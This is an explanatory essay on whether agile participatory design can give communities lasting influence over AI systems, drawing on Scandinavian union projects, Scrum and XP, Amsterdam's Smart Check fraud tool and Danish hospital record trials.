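# Agile participatory design for AI: can short design cycles give communities lasting influence?

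## Participatory design, agile development and how AI systems are built

Participatory design means designing a system with the people who will use it or be affected by it, and giving them a share in the decisions. Agile development means building software in short cycles, usually of one to six weeks. Each cycle ends in a working version that people review before the team plans the next cycle. Agile participatory design combines the two for artificial intelligence (AI). Hossain and Ahmed (2021) gave it that name in *Towards a New Participatory Approach for Designing Artificial Intelligence and Data-Driven Technologies*, where they proposed involving marginalised communities in several phases of an AI project. Other researchers have made similar proposals under other names.

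Revising a system every few weeks can help people shape it, but may not give them lasting influence. Most people find it easier to criticise a working system than a written plan, and a team that hears a complaint in week three has less to undo than one that hears it after two years. But people may comment on twenty versions without any say over what goes into the next one, or win a change that a later release removes. The two approaches also began with different aims. Participatory design started with trade unions that wanted more power over computers at work, while agile development started with programmers who wanted to keep up with changing requirements.

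### The union projects

In the early 1970s Scandinavian employers were bringing computers onto the shop floor. Unions there had many members, central bargaining and close ties to social democratic parties that were often in government. The Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union (NJMF) responded with its own research project, which Bødker and Kyng date to 1971–73 in *Participatory Design that Matters* (2018). The project began conventionally, with a plan for two researchers and two union staff members to study computer-based planning systems while local unions at four workplaces acted as reference groups. Ehn, a researcher on the two later projects described below, recounts in the 1992 history *Scandinavian Design* that the union people could not apply the findings to their daily work.

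The project therefore reversed its structure, so that the local unions chose the problems and the researchers assisted them. Groups of members met for two to three hours at least twice a week, studied their company's systems and put demands to management. At one factory, Bødker and Kyng report, the project showed that a new production planning system would inevitably lead to more overtime. The system's shop-floor terminals also took data from the workers but provided them with none.

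The best-known result was a set of contracts called data agreements. A local union signed the first in early 1974, and the national union and employers' federations signed a central one in April 1975. The central agreement required management to tell shop stewards about computer systems, in language non-specialists could follow, before putting its decisions into effect, and to give them access to the documentation. The unions gained the right to know and to object early without designing any software.

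Demos, a Swedish project that ran from 1975 to 1979, worked with unions at a newspaper, a metal factory, a department store and a locomotive repair shop in Örebro. In 1974 the State Railways had told the repair shop's union that a planning system called ISA-KLAR was coming. The system would split each repair into tiny steps (fetch two tools, go to the carriage, crawl into position, remove the cotter pin) and prescribe their order and timing. Management formed project groups to introduce it, each with at least one union representative. By Ehn's account, this gave the union very little influence. Management and its consultants kept developing the system under cover of technical discussion, and how the shop should plan its work was never on the agenda.

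In March 1976 the union set up a separate investigation group of 14 people. At first it wanted the Demos researchers only to check the task timings. After some discussion they agreed that the larger danger was the loss of skilled work, and the group demanded that ISA-KLAR stop until an agreement regulated its design and use. The central union backed the demand and management officially accepted it. Repair workers, together with a supervisor and a production technician, then drew up an alternative in which every worker learned every task and the teams planned their own work. They argued that the shop could run well without ISA-KLAR.

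Ehn openly sided with the unions, and the Demos researchers never evaluated the long-term effects. A later report on the railway, which Ehn quotes, suggests that the effects lasted about a decade. It attributes them to the union's own perspective, its use of the collective agreement and a real dialogue with management, and notes that the shop had meanwhile acquired a director who largely shared the union's view of efficient organisation. The director's appointment may have been luck. Four years also passed between the announcement of the system and the union's list of demands in May 1978, far longer than a cycle of a few weeks.

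Sweden's Joint Regulation Act, in force from January 1977, helped by requiring employers to negotiate with the local union before making major changes in production. But if the talks failed, the employer still decided.

By the end of the decade the researchers had found that unions had only limited influence over how a workplace introduced technology, partly because the systems on sale offered so few alternatives. The Utopia project (1981–84) tried to build an alternative. Researchers and the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union designed tools for newspaper page make-up and image processing. They made little progress with interviews, written specifications and diagrams of information flow. The work improved when the researchers built mock-ups, on which the graphic workers could lay out pages and show what their craft required. Several newspapers tried the resulting system, but the vendor ran short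 of capital and sold the rights to a company interested mainly in image processing.

The use of mock-ups and prototypes outlasted the product. Bødker and Kyng, who complain that participatory design has since drifted towards small issues, call these methods more or less a coincidence of the early projects. Those projects aimed for workplace democracy and worker influence over technology. Nobody had planned participatory design at the start. The researchers developed it because it served those aims, and it later spread without the unions.

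Participatory design has spread far beyond its origins. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) catalogues AI projects with Wikipedia editors, schoolteachers, families and urban farming communities, often involving workshops or design sessions. Few such groups have anything like a union to support them. More recently, *AMINA* (2026) describes an AI assistant for immigrant nonprofit organisations. Its researchers first interviewed people about their difficulties, then held a co-design session in which participants mapped their expectations, constructed imaginary users and proposed features. The researchers describe this as a further cycle of an iterative process, but it consisted of understanding and planning, whereas a cycle in agile development has to produce working software.

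### One agile cycle

Agile development is a family of methods whose advocates published a manifesto with four preferences. *Participatory Design Activities and Agile Software Development* (Kautz, 2010) lists them: individuals and interactions over processes and tools, working software over comprehensive documentation, customer collaboration over contract negotiation, and responding to change over following a plan. Scrum is the most useful of these methods to know in detail. Its originators set out its rules in a few pages in *The Scrum Guide* (Schwaber and Sutherland, 2020). A Scrum team typically has ten people or fewer and works in cycles called sprints, which last a month at most.

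Suppose a team builds appointment software for a clinic and works in one-month sprints. It keeps all the work it might do, such as text-message reminders, a Polish translation and a faster search, in an ordered list called the backlog. The sprint opens with a planning meeting of up to eight hours. The team agrees on a goal for the month, and the developers pick backlog items that serve it and break them into tasks of a day or less. While they build, they meet for fifteen minutes each working day to check progress and adjust the plan.

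The team holds two more meetings at the end of the month. In the sprint review, which lasts up to four hours, it demonstrates what it has built to "key stakeholders" and discusses with them what to do next, which may change the backlog. In the retrospective, which lasts up to three hours, the team examines how it worked, including what went well, which assumptions were wrong and what to do differently, and the next sprint starts immediately afterwards.

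Three roles share this work. Developers build the product and decide how to build it. A Scrum master coaches the team and removes obstacles. The product owner is accountable for the product's value and decides the order of the backlog, and so, in practice, what gets built soon and what waits. Schwaber and Sutherland write that the product owner is one person, not a committee, that the whole organisation must respect that person's decisions, and that anyone who wants to change the backlog must convince the product owner.

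Scrum gives a patient at the clinic at most a few chances to take part. The team may invite outsiders to advise at a planning meeting. The review is the only regular meeting that includes stakeholders, and the rules don't require the team to count patients as stakeholders. Even a patient who attends every review gets no more than four hours a month, while the Norwegian union groups met for at least four hours a week, on questions they had chosen themselves.

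Extreme Programming (XP), another agile method, appears to give users a larger role. *Extreme Participation* (Rittenbruch, McEwan and colleagues, 2002) describes cycles, called iterations, of one to four weeks, with a release to the client organisation every two to four months. One team member acts as the "customer", a delegate of the user community, and writes user stories, each of which describes a wanted feature in two or three sentences. In the planning game, the customer sorts the stories into vital, valuable and nice to have, the developers sort them by how reliably they can estimate the work, and together they decide what fits into the release. The customer also helps to write the acceptance tests, which define when a story is complete. A story that fails its tests goes back into the pool of stories.

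In principle, the customer's role in agile development gives a user real control over what the team builds, but earlier studies that Kautz reviews found that users rarely took that role. The studies also found that customers with the power to decide could have a poor grasp of what users needed, and that product managers or marketing staff from the development company sometimes acted as the customer. For AI, the gap between the people who make decisions and the people affected can be even wider, because those whose lives a system changes may be neither its customers nor its users.

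Agile development does owe something to the Scandinavian projects. Alistair Cockburn, one of the manifesto's signatories, reprinted extracts from Ehn in an appendix, *Naur, Ehn, Musashi*, where he ranks Ehn with the computer scientist Peter Naur as author of the most compelling and accurate accounts of software development he had seen. Five years later, Cockburn (2006) still found value in them in *Agile Software Development*. He singles out Ehn's use of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of language games, in which words get their meaning from a shared practice. Ehn uses this idea to explain why mock-ups worked with the graphic workers when diagrams had failed. It is a theory of how designers and skilled users come to understand each other, and a programmer can adopt it without adopting the other half of Ehn's work, on agreements, independent investigations and who has the power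 to stop a system.

### The four phases of an AI system

Unlike conventional software, a data-driven system gets much of its behaviour from examples rather than from what programmers write into it, so a community that wants to change the system needs to know where that behaviour comes from. Hossain and Ahmed borrow a four-phase scheme from predictive analytics: objectives, data collection, model development and model application. They also mention research on a healthcare system that predicts which patients will miss their appointments. An imaginary version of that system at the clinic can show what happens in each phase.

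In the objectives phase, somebody decides what to predict and why. The clinic might want to know who needs a reminder, or it might want to double-book the slots of patients who seem unlikely to come. In the data phase, the team gathers past appointments and attendance records and usually cleans them, which determines what the system can learn. If the records show that patients did not attend but not that the bus did not run, the system will learn that people from certain districts are unreliable. In the model phase, the developers fit a mathematical model to those records to produce a probability of absence for each new appointment. In the application phase, the clinic uses the model, and staff decide what happens to a patient with a 70% risk of absence.

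When a patient finds every appointment double-booked, the problem becomes visible on the receptionist's screen, but the complaint could belong to any of the four.

Many current systems complicate this scheme because the organisation that runs them did not build the model. It rents a large, general-purpose AI model, which an outside company has trained on vast amounts of data for many uses, and builds a local system on top. If the clinic uses such a model for an assistant that answers patients' questions, it still chooses the objective and the application. It can also write the model's instructions, supply documents for it to draw on and sometimes train it further on local examples. But the supplier chose the original data and built the model, and may replace it with a new version on its own schedule. Patients can therefore persuade the clinic to make a change that it has no means of making.

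### Kinds of influence

"Participation" can mean anything from answering a questionnaire to holding a veto. Three sets of distinctions help separate these cases, two of them from researchers whose work Kautz summarises.

Clement (1994) distinguished two purposes of participation. Functional empowerment gives participants a system with which they can do their work well and to their own satisfaction. Democratic empowerment gives them a mandate to take part in workplace decisions, including decisions about the system itself. Users can gain the first without the second, as Kautz's case shows. Kautz studied an operations system built with XP for a German city's water company and, after interviewing eleven people on both sides of the project, concluded that the users had gained functional empowerment. They took part in feedback and testing, and one of the company's managers reported that they were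 very satisfied. The same manager listed as a benefit that better planning in one department had made it possible to reduce staff. People could sincerely call such a project a success, but a trade unionist of the 1970s would have asked who decided on the staff cuts.

Damodaran (1996) distinguished three user roles. In an informative role, users supply information about the work or let designers observe it. In a consultative role, they comment on solutions that the designers have already prepared. In a participative role, they actively work on the design and have the power to decide on the solution. By these definitions, a stakeholder at a Scrum review usually has a consultative role, however many reviews there are, and the customer in XP has a participative one.

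Depth of change is how far a revision reaches. The shallowest level is how a system looks. For example, the clinic's screen might show "may need a reminder" instead of a percentage. The next level is how the system behaves. The Norwegian factory's terminals only took data in, and they would have changed at this level if they had started giving workers information about production. A deeper level is what the system is for, as when the clinic stops using its predictions to double-book patients and uses them to offer transport. The deepest level is whether the system exists at all, which the Örebro union questioned when it demanded a halt to ISA-KLAR.

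Short cycles suit some of these levels better than others. A new label or function fits easily into a backlog, and a determined product owner can also change what a product is for. A backlog, though, lists work on a product that somebody has already decided to have. Schwaber and Sutherland allow the product owner to cancel a sprint whose goal has become obsolete, but they provide no meeting in which stakeholders could cancel the product.

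## Proposals to involve communities in agile AI development

Scrum gives the patients of the imaginary clinic a few hours a month to comment and no vote. Several groups of researchers think short cycles could give communities more say if teams changed who takes part, in which phases and with what powers.

### The case for short cycles

In *Towards Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics*, Hundt, Schuller and Kacianka (2023) argue that teams should look for unfairness early, when it has often done less harm and is easier to fix. One of their examples is emotion recognition, software that infers feelings from a face. Microsoft withdrew its version over ethical concerns, including that it can harm disabled people whose facial responses vary. A research project on AI for autistic adults also used emotion recognition, and the team wound the project down after participants reacted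 badly to it. Hundt and colleagues consider that a good outcome.

Agile programmers also work in ways that make the software easy to change. In XP, as Rittenbruch and colleagues describe it, any developer may change any part of the code, programmers write code in pairs, and the team builds the simplest thing that solves the current cycle's problem. This helps a team get over "release fear", its reluctance to show people unfinished work.

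Early versions have since become even easier to make. For *Vibe Coding in Product Teams*, Li and Hou (2025) interviewed 22 people who describe what they want in ordinary language and let an AI model write the prototype. A community group could plausibly use such tools to compare several versions of a screen in one afternoon. But the interviewees also complained of unreliable code, and Li and Hou found that the push for fast prototypes competes with reflection on the product's purpose. A prototype screen is also much easier to replace than the data and model behind it.

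Proponents also argue that people judge a working system better than a description of one. *Co-design of a Smartphone App for People Living With Dementia* (Fox, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes an app that asks users to take short memory tests several times a day to track how their thinking fluctuates. The research team's colleagues with experience of cognitive impairment reviewed the first prototype and suggested adding pictures to make it more appealing. When people with dementia and carers tried it at a workshop, the pictures distracted them from the written instructions, and the onion looked too much like the apple, a problem that an interview or a written specification probably would not have revealed.

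Finally, proponents want people involved in every phase, because a single consultation usually comes after the important choices. According to *AI From the Margins (AIM)* (2026), participation typically starts after somebody has defined the problem and the criteria for success, which leaves minoritised communities little room to change what a system is for. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Producing AI*, reviewed the literature and also found that most projects involve people briefly or in one phase, while experts keep control of the problem definition and of what happens after launch. Stimson and Raper (2024), in *Participatory AI*, call one session at the start or end of a project box-ticking at best, and at worst a way to extract people's insights for profit.

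Together, these proposals make a good argument for starting early and meeting often, but the argument depends on the important decisions still being open when the first cycle begins. If a city has already bought a fraud-detection tool and announced the savings, claimants who join in the first week have still missed the decision to buy it.

### More voices in the planning game

XP was a natural place to start because its customer already helps decide what the team builds. But when Rittenbruch and colleagues compared XP with participatory design, they found the user's role too limited. XP lets the client organisation choose a customer who has only a general view of the work. User stories tend to describe one function at a time, while the scenarios that participatory designers write with users often cover a whole working situation. XP also does not include workplace studies, and customers who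 spend months among programmers may begin to think like them.

The researchers had run into this last problem themselves while building the Social Portal at an Australian research centre. The portal was a personal web page on which people could recommend links and send short messages to friends or colleagues. Because it had no users yet, the team built a first version and persuaded two colleagues to act as customers, one from the centre's business development section and one from another research project. Both were satisfied with the result, but new users found the portal increasingly difficult to use as it developed, because the two customers no longer noticed what would confuse newcomers.

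The team responded by opening up the planning game, adding a feedback form to the prototype so that any user could write a story. Stories then piled up faster than the customers could read them, so the team appointed a "gardener", who merged duplicates, removed outdated stories, asked writers what they had meant and sometimes added a paper mock-up. The gardener explained the stories at planning meetings but had no say in which ones were chosen.

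Two new members, a "user-evaluation customer" and a "design customer", did have a say. The user-evaluation customer brought in problems from two studies of people who were not in the room, and rated each problem by how often it occurred and how urgent it was. In one study, ten first-time users talked aloud while they worked through half an hour of tasks. In the other, staff from departments such as accounts and training tried the portal together in five sessions. The design customer put forward the designers' own ideas, which XP had made no provision for. These two and the original customers then negotiated over a common pool of stories.

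The customers liked the tidier stories, and preliminary studies suggested that new users found the portal easier to use. Rittenbruch and colleagues give no figures, and the trial did not involve AI and took place largely within their own organisation. Still, their observation that customers can be satisfied while users struggle probably applies to AI projects too. *Lessons Learned to Improve the UX Practices in Agile Projects* (2022), a study of data science and automation projects, reports that when customers relay messages between the agile team and the end users, the team can misunderstand concepts from the users' work.

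Their remedy, a form inside the software, transfers less well because only people who open the software can fill it in. A benefit claimant, for example, never sees the caseworker's screen.

### Participants and allied managers

Hossain and Ahmed's proposal includes people who never use the software. They would involve members of marginalised communities, activists and others whom they call "engaged partners" across the phases of an AI project, from setting its objectives to its application. They also recommend alliances with management and respond to doubts that Bratteteig and Verne had raised about participatory design for AI.

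The alliances with managers are a realistic idea because managers control budgets and can make a team act on what a community asks for. The Örebro repair workers may have owed part of their decade of influence to a director who agreed with them. But Hossain and Ahmed also leave approval of the model to the allied managers. Participants could spend months on the objective and the data, then have to wait for the managers to decide whether the model is good enough. In Damodaran's terms, their role at that point would be consultative.

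Hossain and Ahmed leave open whether participants help to choose the algorithm, the procedure that turns data into predictions. Claimants have an obvious interest in that choice, because a team may have to decide between a short list of points that a claimant could add up by hand and a complicated model that catches more errors but that no caseworker can explain over the phone.

Hossain and Ahmed also set no length for a cycle. A team could follow the proposal and show people a new version every three weeks, or twice a year. This is a large gap for a method with "agile" in its name, so we can't tell from the 2021 text alone whether short cycles help. They presented the method untested and named testing as the next step.

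Stimson and Raper would have end users, rather than the product owner, judge whether the product meets the requirements. By "end users" they mean everyone the system would affect, which would include claimants. They start from the five conventional steps of software development: requirements, design, development, testing and maintenance. Agile teams revisit these steps instead of completing each one once, as older methods do. Stimson and Raper would involve end users at most of the steps, to the extent that each person wants. Business analysts and technical architects would defer to end users on how well the design reflects what they asked for.

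They also write that authentic collaboration "inevitably" makes people more willing to accept a technology and keep using it. That seems too optimistic, because some people will look closely at a system and decide they don't want it.

### A committee that can stop the project

Hundt and colleagues do plan for that outcome, and their proposal is the most detailed. They place Scrum's meetings, roles and cycles of two to four weeks inside a longer sequence. A team identifies the project and secures funding, builds and tests in repeated cycles, runs a limited pilot and then a controlled trial, and finally deploys the system and keeps assessing it until the team retires it.

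Between phases, the team asks "gating questions". Before building starts, these include whether a technical solution is appropriate, whether a simpler approach exists and whether the team has the resources for the whole process. After the early cycles, the team asks whether people will use the system, and before wider release, whether it is safe for the minoritised groups it affects. Once the system is running, the team asks whether there is still a good reason to maintain it. A worrying answer can lead to a pause for a safety and ethics review, in which stopping has to be a serious option.

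At Scrum planning meetings and retrospectives, the team can also ask how each item of work affects particular groups, such as older or disabled people. If the team thinks an item won't affect some group, it should assume that it has missed something and create a priority task to find out. Developers, participants and other stakeholders can also score the project from −2 to 2 on matters such as pay, accessibility and how it responds to feedback. Hundt and colleagues suspect that most current projects would get at least one −2.

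Their largest departure from Scrum is a governing committee, which might meet once per cycle. Participants (potential users and other people the project affects) hold half the seats plus one. Product owners, managers, researchers and developers share the rest. The committee sets the project's direction and makes major ethical decisions by majority vote. Pausing the project requires more than 33% of the votes, but a single person can pause it where safety is critical. Stopping it requires more than 50%, and winding it down permanently requires more than 66%.

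On a committee of ten, six members would be participants. Any four members could pause the project. The six participants could stop it on their own if they all agreed, but they would need a seventh vote, from the staff side, to wind it down.

Hundt and colleagues offer a toolkit from which each project picks what suits it, and they present the committee as one illustrative model, so it is unclear how firmly the proposal would bind an organisation. Their diagram lists a "binding equity agreement" among the preparations, but they don't explain who signs it or what happens to someone who breaks it. They assume that the organisation supports the effort, and they warn that an executive or lead researcher can override the process. In the 2024 version, they add that academic and industry experts had given formal feedback on the proposal, which is useful but doesn't test it in practice.

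Mushkani and colleagues also want communities to have a veto. Their lifecycle starts with "co-framing", in which citizens, specialists and developers define the problem together, and ends with "co-maintenance". They developed it from four three-hour workshops in Montreal with twenty people: nine researchers, six industry practitioners and five civil-society advocates. One participant said that decisions had to move closer to the communities that live with the outcomes. The workshops show that professionals in the field find the proposal persuasive, but they can't show what happens when a community uses its veto against an organisation that has already spent the money.

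### The nearest thing to a test

No published study appears to have tried Hossain and Ahmed's method since 2021. The dementia app comes closest to what they describe, although it isn't an AI system. Fox and colleagues built it with Scrum in three-week cycles and wanted people with dementia and their carers to share in the decisions.

The researchers made an unusual choice of product owner, the research group's public involvement officer, who ran the workshops and spoke for the participants at planning meetings. They chose a proxy partly because time was short and partly to spare people with dementia the burden of regular meetings. Scrum's rules allow a proxy, and this choice put an advocate for the users in charge of the backlog.

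The participants changed the app considerably. Fox and colleagues count 13 design changes, and they also removed a memory test that participants found too hard. The name changed from Health-e-Mind to MyMindCheck after people at the first workshop discussed words on flashcards. Problems the team fixed after the early workshops did not come up again.

Developers worked in three-week cycles, but participants saw the product only every few months. Seven people came to the first workshop and six to the second, which took place seven months later, long enough for about ten cycles. Only three people attended both. Two months after the second workshop, four current or former carers used the app for a week and then discussed it. Nobody with a dementia diagnosis took part in that stage.

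Fox and colleagues had no comparison group and did not treat the workshop feedback as research data, so their evidence is a count of changes and their own reflections. This supports the argument that people who try a working version spot problems that experts miss. It is weak evidence about deeper influence, because nobody disputed the app's purpose and the testers wanted roughly what the researchers wanted. Claimants and a fraud department are unlikely to share goals in this way.

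### Three cycles of a benefit-screening tool

A hypothetical city wants a model to flag benefit applications for fraud checks. The Dutch algorithm register, algoritmes.overheid.nl, describes a similar tool in Amsterdam called Smart Check, which used 15 data points and learned from past cases to label applications as worth investigating or not. An employee then checked the result. The hypothetical city adopts Hundt and colleagues' committee, with six claimants and four members of staff, and works in four-week cycles.

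The claimants have their best opportunity to influence the project before the first cycle, when the committee asks whether a simpler approach exists. One claimant says that most wrong applications come from a confusing question about shared housing. The city could rewrite the form instead of building a model. Suppose the committee agrees to rewrite the form and also to explore the model.

In cycle one there is no model yet. The team gathers old applications and shows the committee the list of data points, along with some past cases with the names removed. The claimants notice that the records show whom officers chose to investigate, not who had received money wrongly. A model trained on those choices would copy the officers' habits. The claimants ask the team to use the outcomes of investigations instead, and to drop year of birth. The team adds these requests to the backlog for the next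 cycle.

In cycle two, the team trains a simple first model and runs it on old applications, so it can't hurt anyone. The claimants bring two invented cases: a cleaner whose hours change every week, and a woman who has just left her partner and is staying at her sister's address. The model flags both. The claimants want the team to stop treating irregular income as suspicious, so they turn the cleaner's case into a test of change, a stored check that the team repeats on every new version. *Botender* (2025), which describes a system that helps communities design AI agents together, includes a similar feature for rerunning cases a community has already resolved.

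Cycle two may well overrun, which might leave the claimants with nothing to try at the review. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) reports that preparing data and tuning models often take longer than one sprint and that teams can't estimate the work reliably.

The proposals would also treat the claimants most differently in cycle two. Under Hossain and Ahmed's version, a sympathetic manager would approve the model at the end of the cycle, and the claimants might or might not have helped choose the algorithm. Stimson and Raper would let the claimants judge whether the model met the requirements. In the extended XP of Rittenbruch and colleagues, a few customers would meet to negotiate which changes came next, and most claimants would be represented there only by findings from interviews.

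In cycle three, caseworkers try the tool on a small number of new applications. The claimants read the letters the city sends and talk to people who received them. The flags are fairly accurate, but flagged applicants wait three weeks longer for money, and some fall behind on rent. Making the letter more polite would be a shallow response. The city could also pay people while it checks their applications, which changes how the system behaves, or use the model to find applicants who have asked for less than they are owed, which changes its purpose. If the staff refuse all of these changes, four votes pause the project and six stop it.

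So within twelve weeks the claimants could have changed the data, the model and perhaps the purpose. This is the strongest form of the proponents' case, and it assumes that the city follows the rules when it loses the vote.

### What happened in Amsterdam

In practice, Amsterdam consulted its Participatieraad (participation council), a standing body of up to 15 members drawn from citizens and interest groups. According to the research platform openresearch.amsterdam, the developers of Smart Check (Slimme Check) gave the council a detailed presentation at the end of 2021 on the tool's purpose, data and bias analysis. The council took time to deliberate and, in March 2022, formally advised the city to stop using the algorithm.

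Its members objected that variables such as year of birth were discriminatory. They also thought the city was processing too much personal data to catch a small percentage of irregular applications, and they worried about the lack of democratic control. The developers removed variables that might be discriminatory and took more care to show that they used personal data responsibly. They then started a pilot on real applications in April 2023.

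The council had asked the city to abandon the tool, but the city improved it instead. In the pilot, the model appeared to outperform the old process, with fewer false alarms, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. In November 2023 Hans de Zwart, a researcher advising the team, recommended ending the project, and the responsible alderman stopped it because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed the following April.

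According to the platform's own account, citizen participation played a crucial role, and the council did identify the concerns that later ended the project. But the developers did not have to follow its advice. Under Hundt and colleagues' voting rules, a majority of participants could have stopped the tool in March 2022, thirteen months before it screened its first real applicant. More frequent meetings would have let the council object sooner and more often, but only a vote would have obliged the developers to stop.

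## The view that design cycles must continue while the system is in use

Amsterdam stopped Smart Check only after trying it on real applications. Simonsen and Hertzum, two computer scientists at Roskilde University in Denmark, argue in *Sustained Participatory Design* (2012) that design projects need more trials of this kind, and earlier. They think revising prototypes in workshops is not enough, because important changes emerge only once people depend on a system for their work.

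Simonsen and Hertzum complain that most participatory design experiments have involved either small systems, often led by researchers, or only the opening stage of a large one, after which the customer invites companies to bid for the contract as usual. Users' involvement in the design can then end before anyone in the organisation has used the system. Simonsen and Hertzum propose continuing the design through a series of real-use trials, in which staff do their actual work with the system for a limited time and then help to revise it.

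### A loop that runs through real work

Each round of their approach has four steps. Users and designers start by naming the changes they want, preferably as effects on the work ("the doctor can finish the ward round alone") rather than features of the software. They then specify and build enough of the system to try it. Next, staff use it under conditions as close as possible to normal work. Finally, everyone evaluates what happened, including unplanned results, some of which become goals for the next round.

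Simonsen and Hertzum take their account of unplanned change from Wanda Orlikowski and Debra Hofman, who distinguished three kinds of organisational change in 1997. An anticipated change is planned and happens as intended, as when the imaginary clinic's text-message reminders lead fewer patients to miss appointments. An emergent change grows out of practice without a decision, as when patients reply to the reminders with questions about their medicines and receptionists get into the habit of answering. An opportunity-based change is a deliberate response to something unexpected, as when the clinic notices these exchanges and sets up an inbox for a nurse.

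A workshop can deal well with anticipated changes, but it is much less likely to reveal emergent ones, such as patients answering an automatic message. In the four-step loop, the evaluation gives the team a chance to notice emergent changes and build on them, although Simonsen and Hertzum don't say who chooses which ones to keep.

### Five days without paper

Problems with a medication system gave the Zealand region of Denmark a practical reason to try this. In 2003–04 the region had introduced the system to about 2,500 users at all its hospitals within five months, working from a central specification. The number of problems that followed surprised the unit in charge of electronic patient records. Its manager, a physician by background, decided that the next module, for clinical notes and decisions, would succeed only if clinicians found it useful. The region therefore planned to introduce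 the new records one ward at a time, as Simonsen and Hertzum recount in *A Regional PD Strategy for EPR Systems* (2006). Another Danish region was meanwhile planning to cut 700 to 900 medical secretaries' jobs as it introduced its own system.

The first ward was the stroke unit at Roskilde County Hospital, which had nine beds and treated about 850 patients a year. Between August and October 2005, its clinicians spent five full days in workshops with project managers from the records unit and designers from the vendor, CSC Scandihealth. The main screens went through up to three versions: a drawing on a flip chart, a set of PowerPoint slides and a running prototype.

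The clinicians wanted a better overview of their patients and easier coordination in three activities. Physicians, nurses and therapists met for a team conference of about 15 minutes each weekday morning. The chief physician then made the ward round, and wanted to be able to do it without a nurse. The nurses held a handover at the start of every shift. In line with national policy, the records unit wanted to divide the nurses' free-text notes into 14 categories of basic care.

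CSC then built the system, connected it to the hospital's existing software and loaded five years of data on more than 300,000 patients. For five days in December, the electronic record replaced paper for every patient on the unit, day and night. The other wards still used paper, so a back office simulated an electronic connection to them. When a clinician sent a request to another ward, the back office printed it, sent it by the usual route and typed in the reply. People who knew the system well, called "shadows", stayed on the unit around the clock to help, because a misunderstanding could have endangered a patient.

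### What changed on the ward

The researchers had measured the same three activities while the unit still used paper. They compared workload, overview and the need to exchange information, using interviews, observation and questionnaires. One questionnaire was the Task Load Index, on which people rate the workload of a task on six scales, such as effort and frustration. Hertzum and Simonsen (2008) concluded in *Positive effects of electronic patient records on three clinical activities* that clinicians had experienced benefits in all three. They expected benefits for patients to follow, but five days is too short to measure those.

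Simonsen and Hertzum found that the benefits at the team conference were uneven. Physicians' ratings improved significantly on all six scales, nurses' ratings on only one, their own performance, and therapists' ratings on none. The conference existed mainly to inform the physicians, which may explain part of the difference. Simonsen and Hertzum believe that the groups' different roles in the design also mattered. The physicians had done the most to configure the conference's screens, the nurses had commented on them, and the therapists had not taken part as a group. With so few people, the evidence is only suggestive, but it is important for any project that treats "the users" as a single group.

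The chief physician got the solo ward round, but this may be a smaller change than it seems, since the 2006 account also mentions that nurses usually had no time to come along even before the trial. Møller-Jensen, Simonsen and Iversen (2006), in *Measuring effects on the clinical practice from a configured EHR*, add that several users missed the system in the days after the trial. These users felt they had given better care but had also spent more time recording and interpreting data.

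The unplanned changes matter most for the argument. Before the trial, one nurse held the paper record at the handover and read out the key points. During the trial, a projector showed the record on the wall, and all the nurses began to read it and work out together how each patient was doing. Nobody had set this as a goal. Halfway through the week, the nurses asked for a panel on the team-conference screen to show their own observations. CSC added it while the system was running, and the nurses chose which observations it showed.

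After the trial, the nurses asked for still more structure in their notes. This surprised the records unit, which had expected them to resist the 14 categories because the reform had come from above. Simonsen and Hertzum attribute the request to the team conference, where the nurses had seen their structured observations become part of the agenda.

This is good evidence that a real-use trial can produce requests that five days of workshops did not, but weaker evidence that workshops could never have produced them, because the physicians had led the design of the conference screen. If the nurses had led it, their panel might have been on the first flip chart.

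### What the trial needed

"Sustained" participatory design is an ambitious name for this experiment, which covered one design cycle. The cycle took about five months, far longer than a Scrum sprint, and included only five days of real use. Simonsen and Hertzum acknowledge that nobody became proficient in that time and that people may show goodwill towards something new for a week.

The trial also needed a lot of help. Møller-Jensen and colleagues report that 16 staff members used the system, supported day and night by shadows and a back office. CSC gave the region free access to its platform, partly because it wanted a successful installation to show other customers. The stroke unit already had detailed treatment guidelines that everyone knew, so the clinicians did not have to decide how to treat patients while learning the software.

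Patients had no part in the design, and Simonsen and Hertzum don't include them among the parties whose interests the project had to reconcile, who ranged from national politicians to the ward's nurses. This limits how far the result applies to people affected by AI. A nurse who dislikes a screen is on the ward, on paid time, and can ask the vendor's staff to change it. A benefit claimant may notice only that a payment is late. If a city tried a fraud model in the same way, its caseworkers would learn the most from the trial, even though most of the risk would fall on claimants.

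Simonsen and Hertzum identify four challenges for anyone who wants to repeat the approach on a large scale:

- **Suitable conditions.** The customer and the vendor must both want to work this way. In Zealand they already knew each other from the medication system, and the vendor had software that it could reconfigure quickly.
- **Many interests.** National authorities wanted standardised records, the vendor wanted a reference, the physicians wanted a faster ward round and the nurses wanted better handovers. Simonsen and Hertzum try to link such goals in a chain. Standardised records, for example, require categories that nurses will actually use, which is a reason to design them with nurses.
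- **Stepwise introduction.** One stroke unit may not represent another, let alone a different specialty. The usual contracts also assume that design is over before an organisation starts using the system.
- **Realistic trials.** A short trial saves money and exposes fewer people to a bad system. A longer one gives users time to learn and unplanned changes time to develop. Safeguards such as the shadows make a trial acceptable, but they also make it less like ordinary work.

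The chain of goals persuades managers by presenting participation as a way to get what they already want, so the nurses cannot use it to argue for a change that benefits only nurses.

### Effects in place of features

Simonsen and Hertzum address several of these problems with effects-driven development, in which the customer and vendor manage a project by the effects that users want from the system. A normal software contract lists functions, and a vendor can deliver all of them without making users' work any easier. An effect is closer to the system's purpose. At the stroke unit, for example, one desired effect was a 90% reduction in the information missing at nursing handovers. The designers can change the screens as often as necessary while the goal stays the same. The two researchers hoped that the customer's payments would eventually depend on whether the effects appeared.

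This would give users influence over later versions, provided they helped write the goals. But the follow-up projects show how easily the real-use stage can be cut back. *Effects-Driven IT Development* (Hertzum and Simonsen, 2011) describes six projects, starting with the stroke unit. In the next one, clinicians from several departments attended six full-day workshops on a system for monitoring patients. A shortage of resources then made the trial shorter and narrower than planned, and the project ended after its evaluation in February 2007.

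A project at three municipal healthcare centres fared worse. Technical problems interrupted its trial in 2008. By the time the developers had fixed them, Danish healthcare staff were on strike. The summer holidays followed, and the team cancelled the measurements.

Another project tried to improve the use of the medication system that had caused so much trouble in 2003–04. On one ward, the researchers and staff made four changes to help nurses record medication in the system instead of elsewhere. Record checks showed the intended improvement, but a final check three months later suggested that it might not last, a kind of problem that a five-day trial can't reveal.

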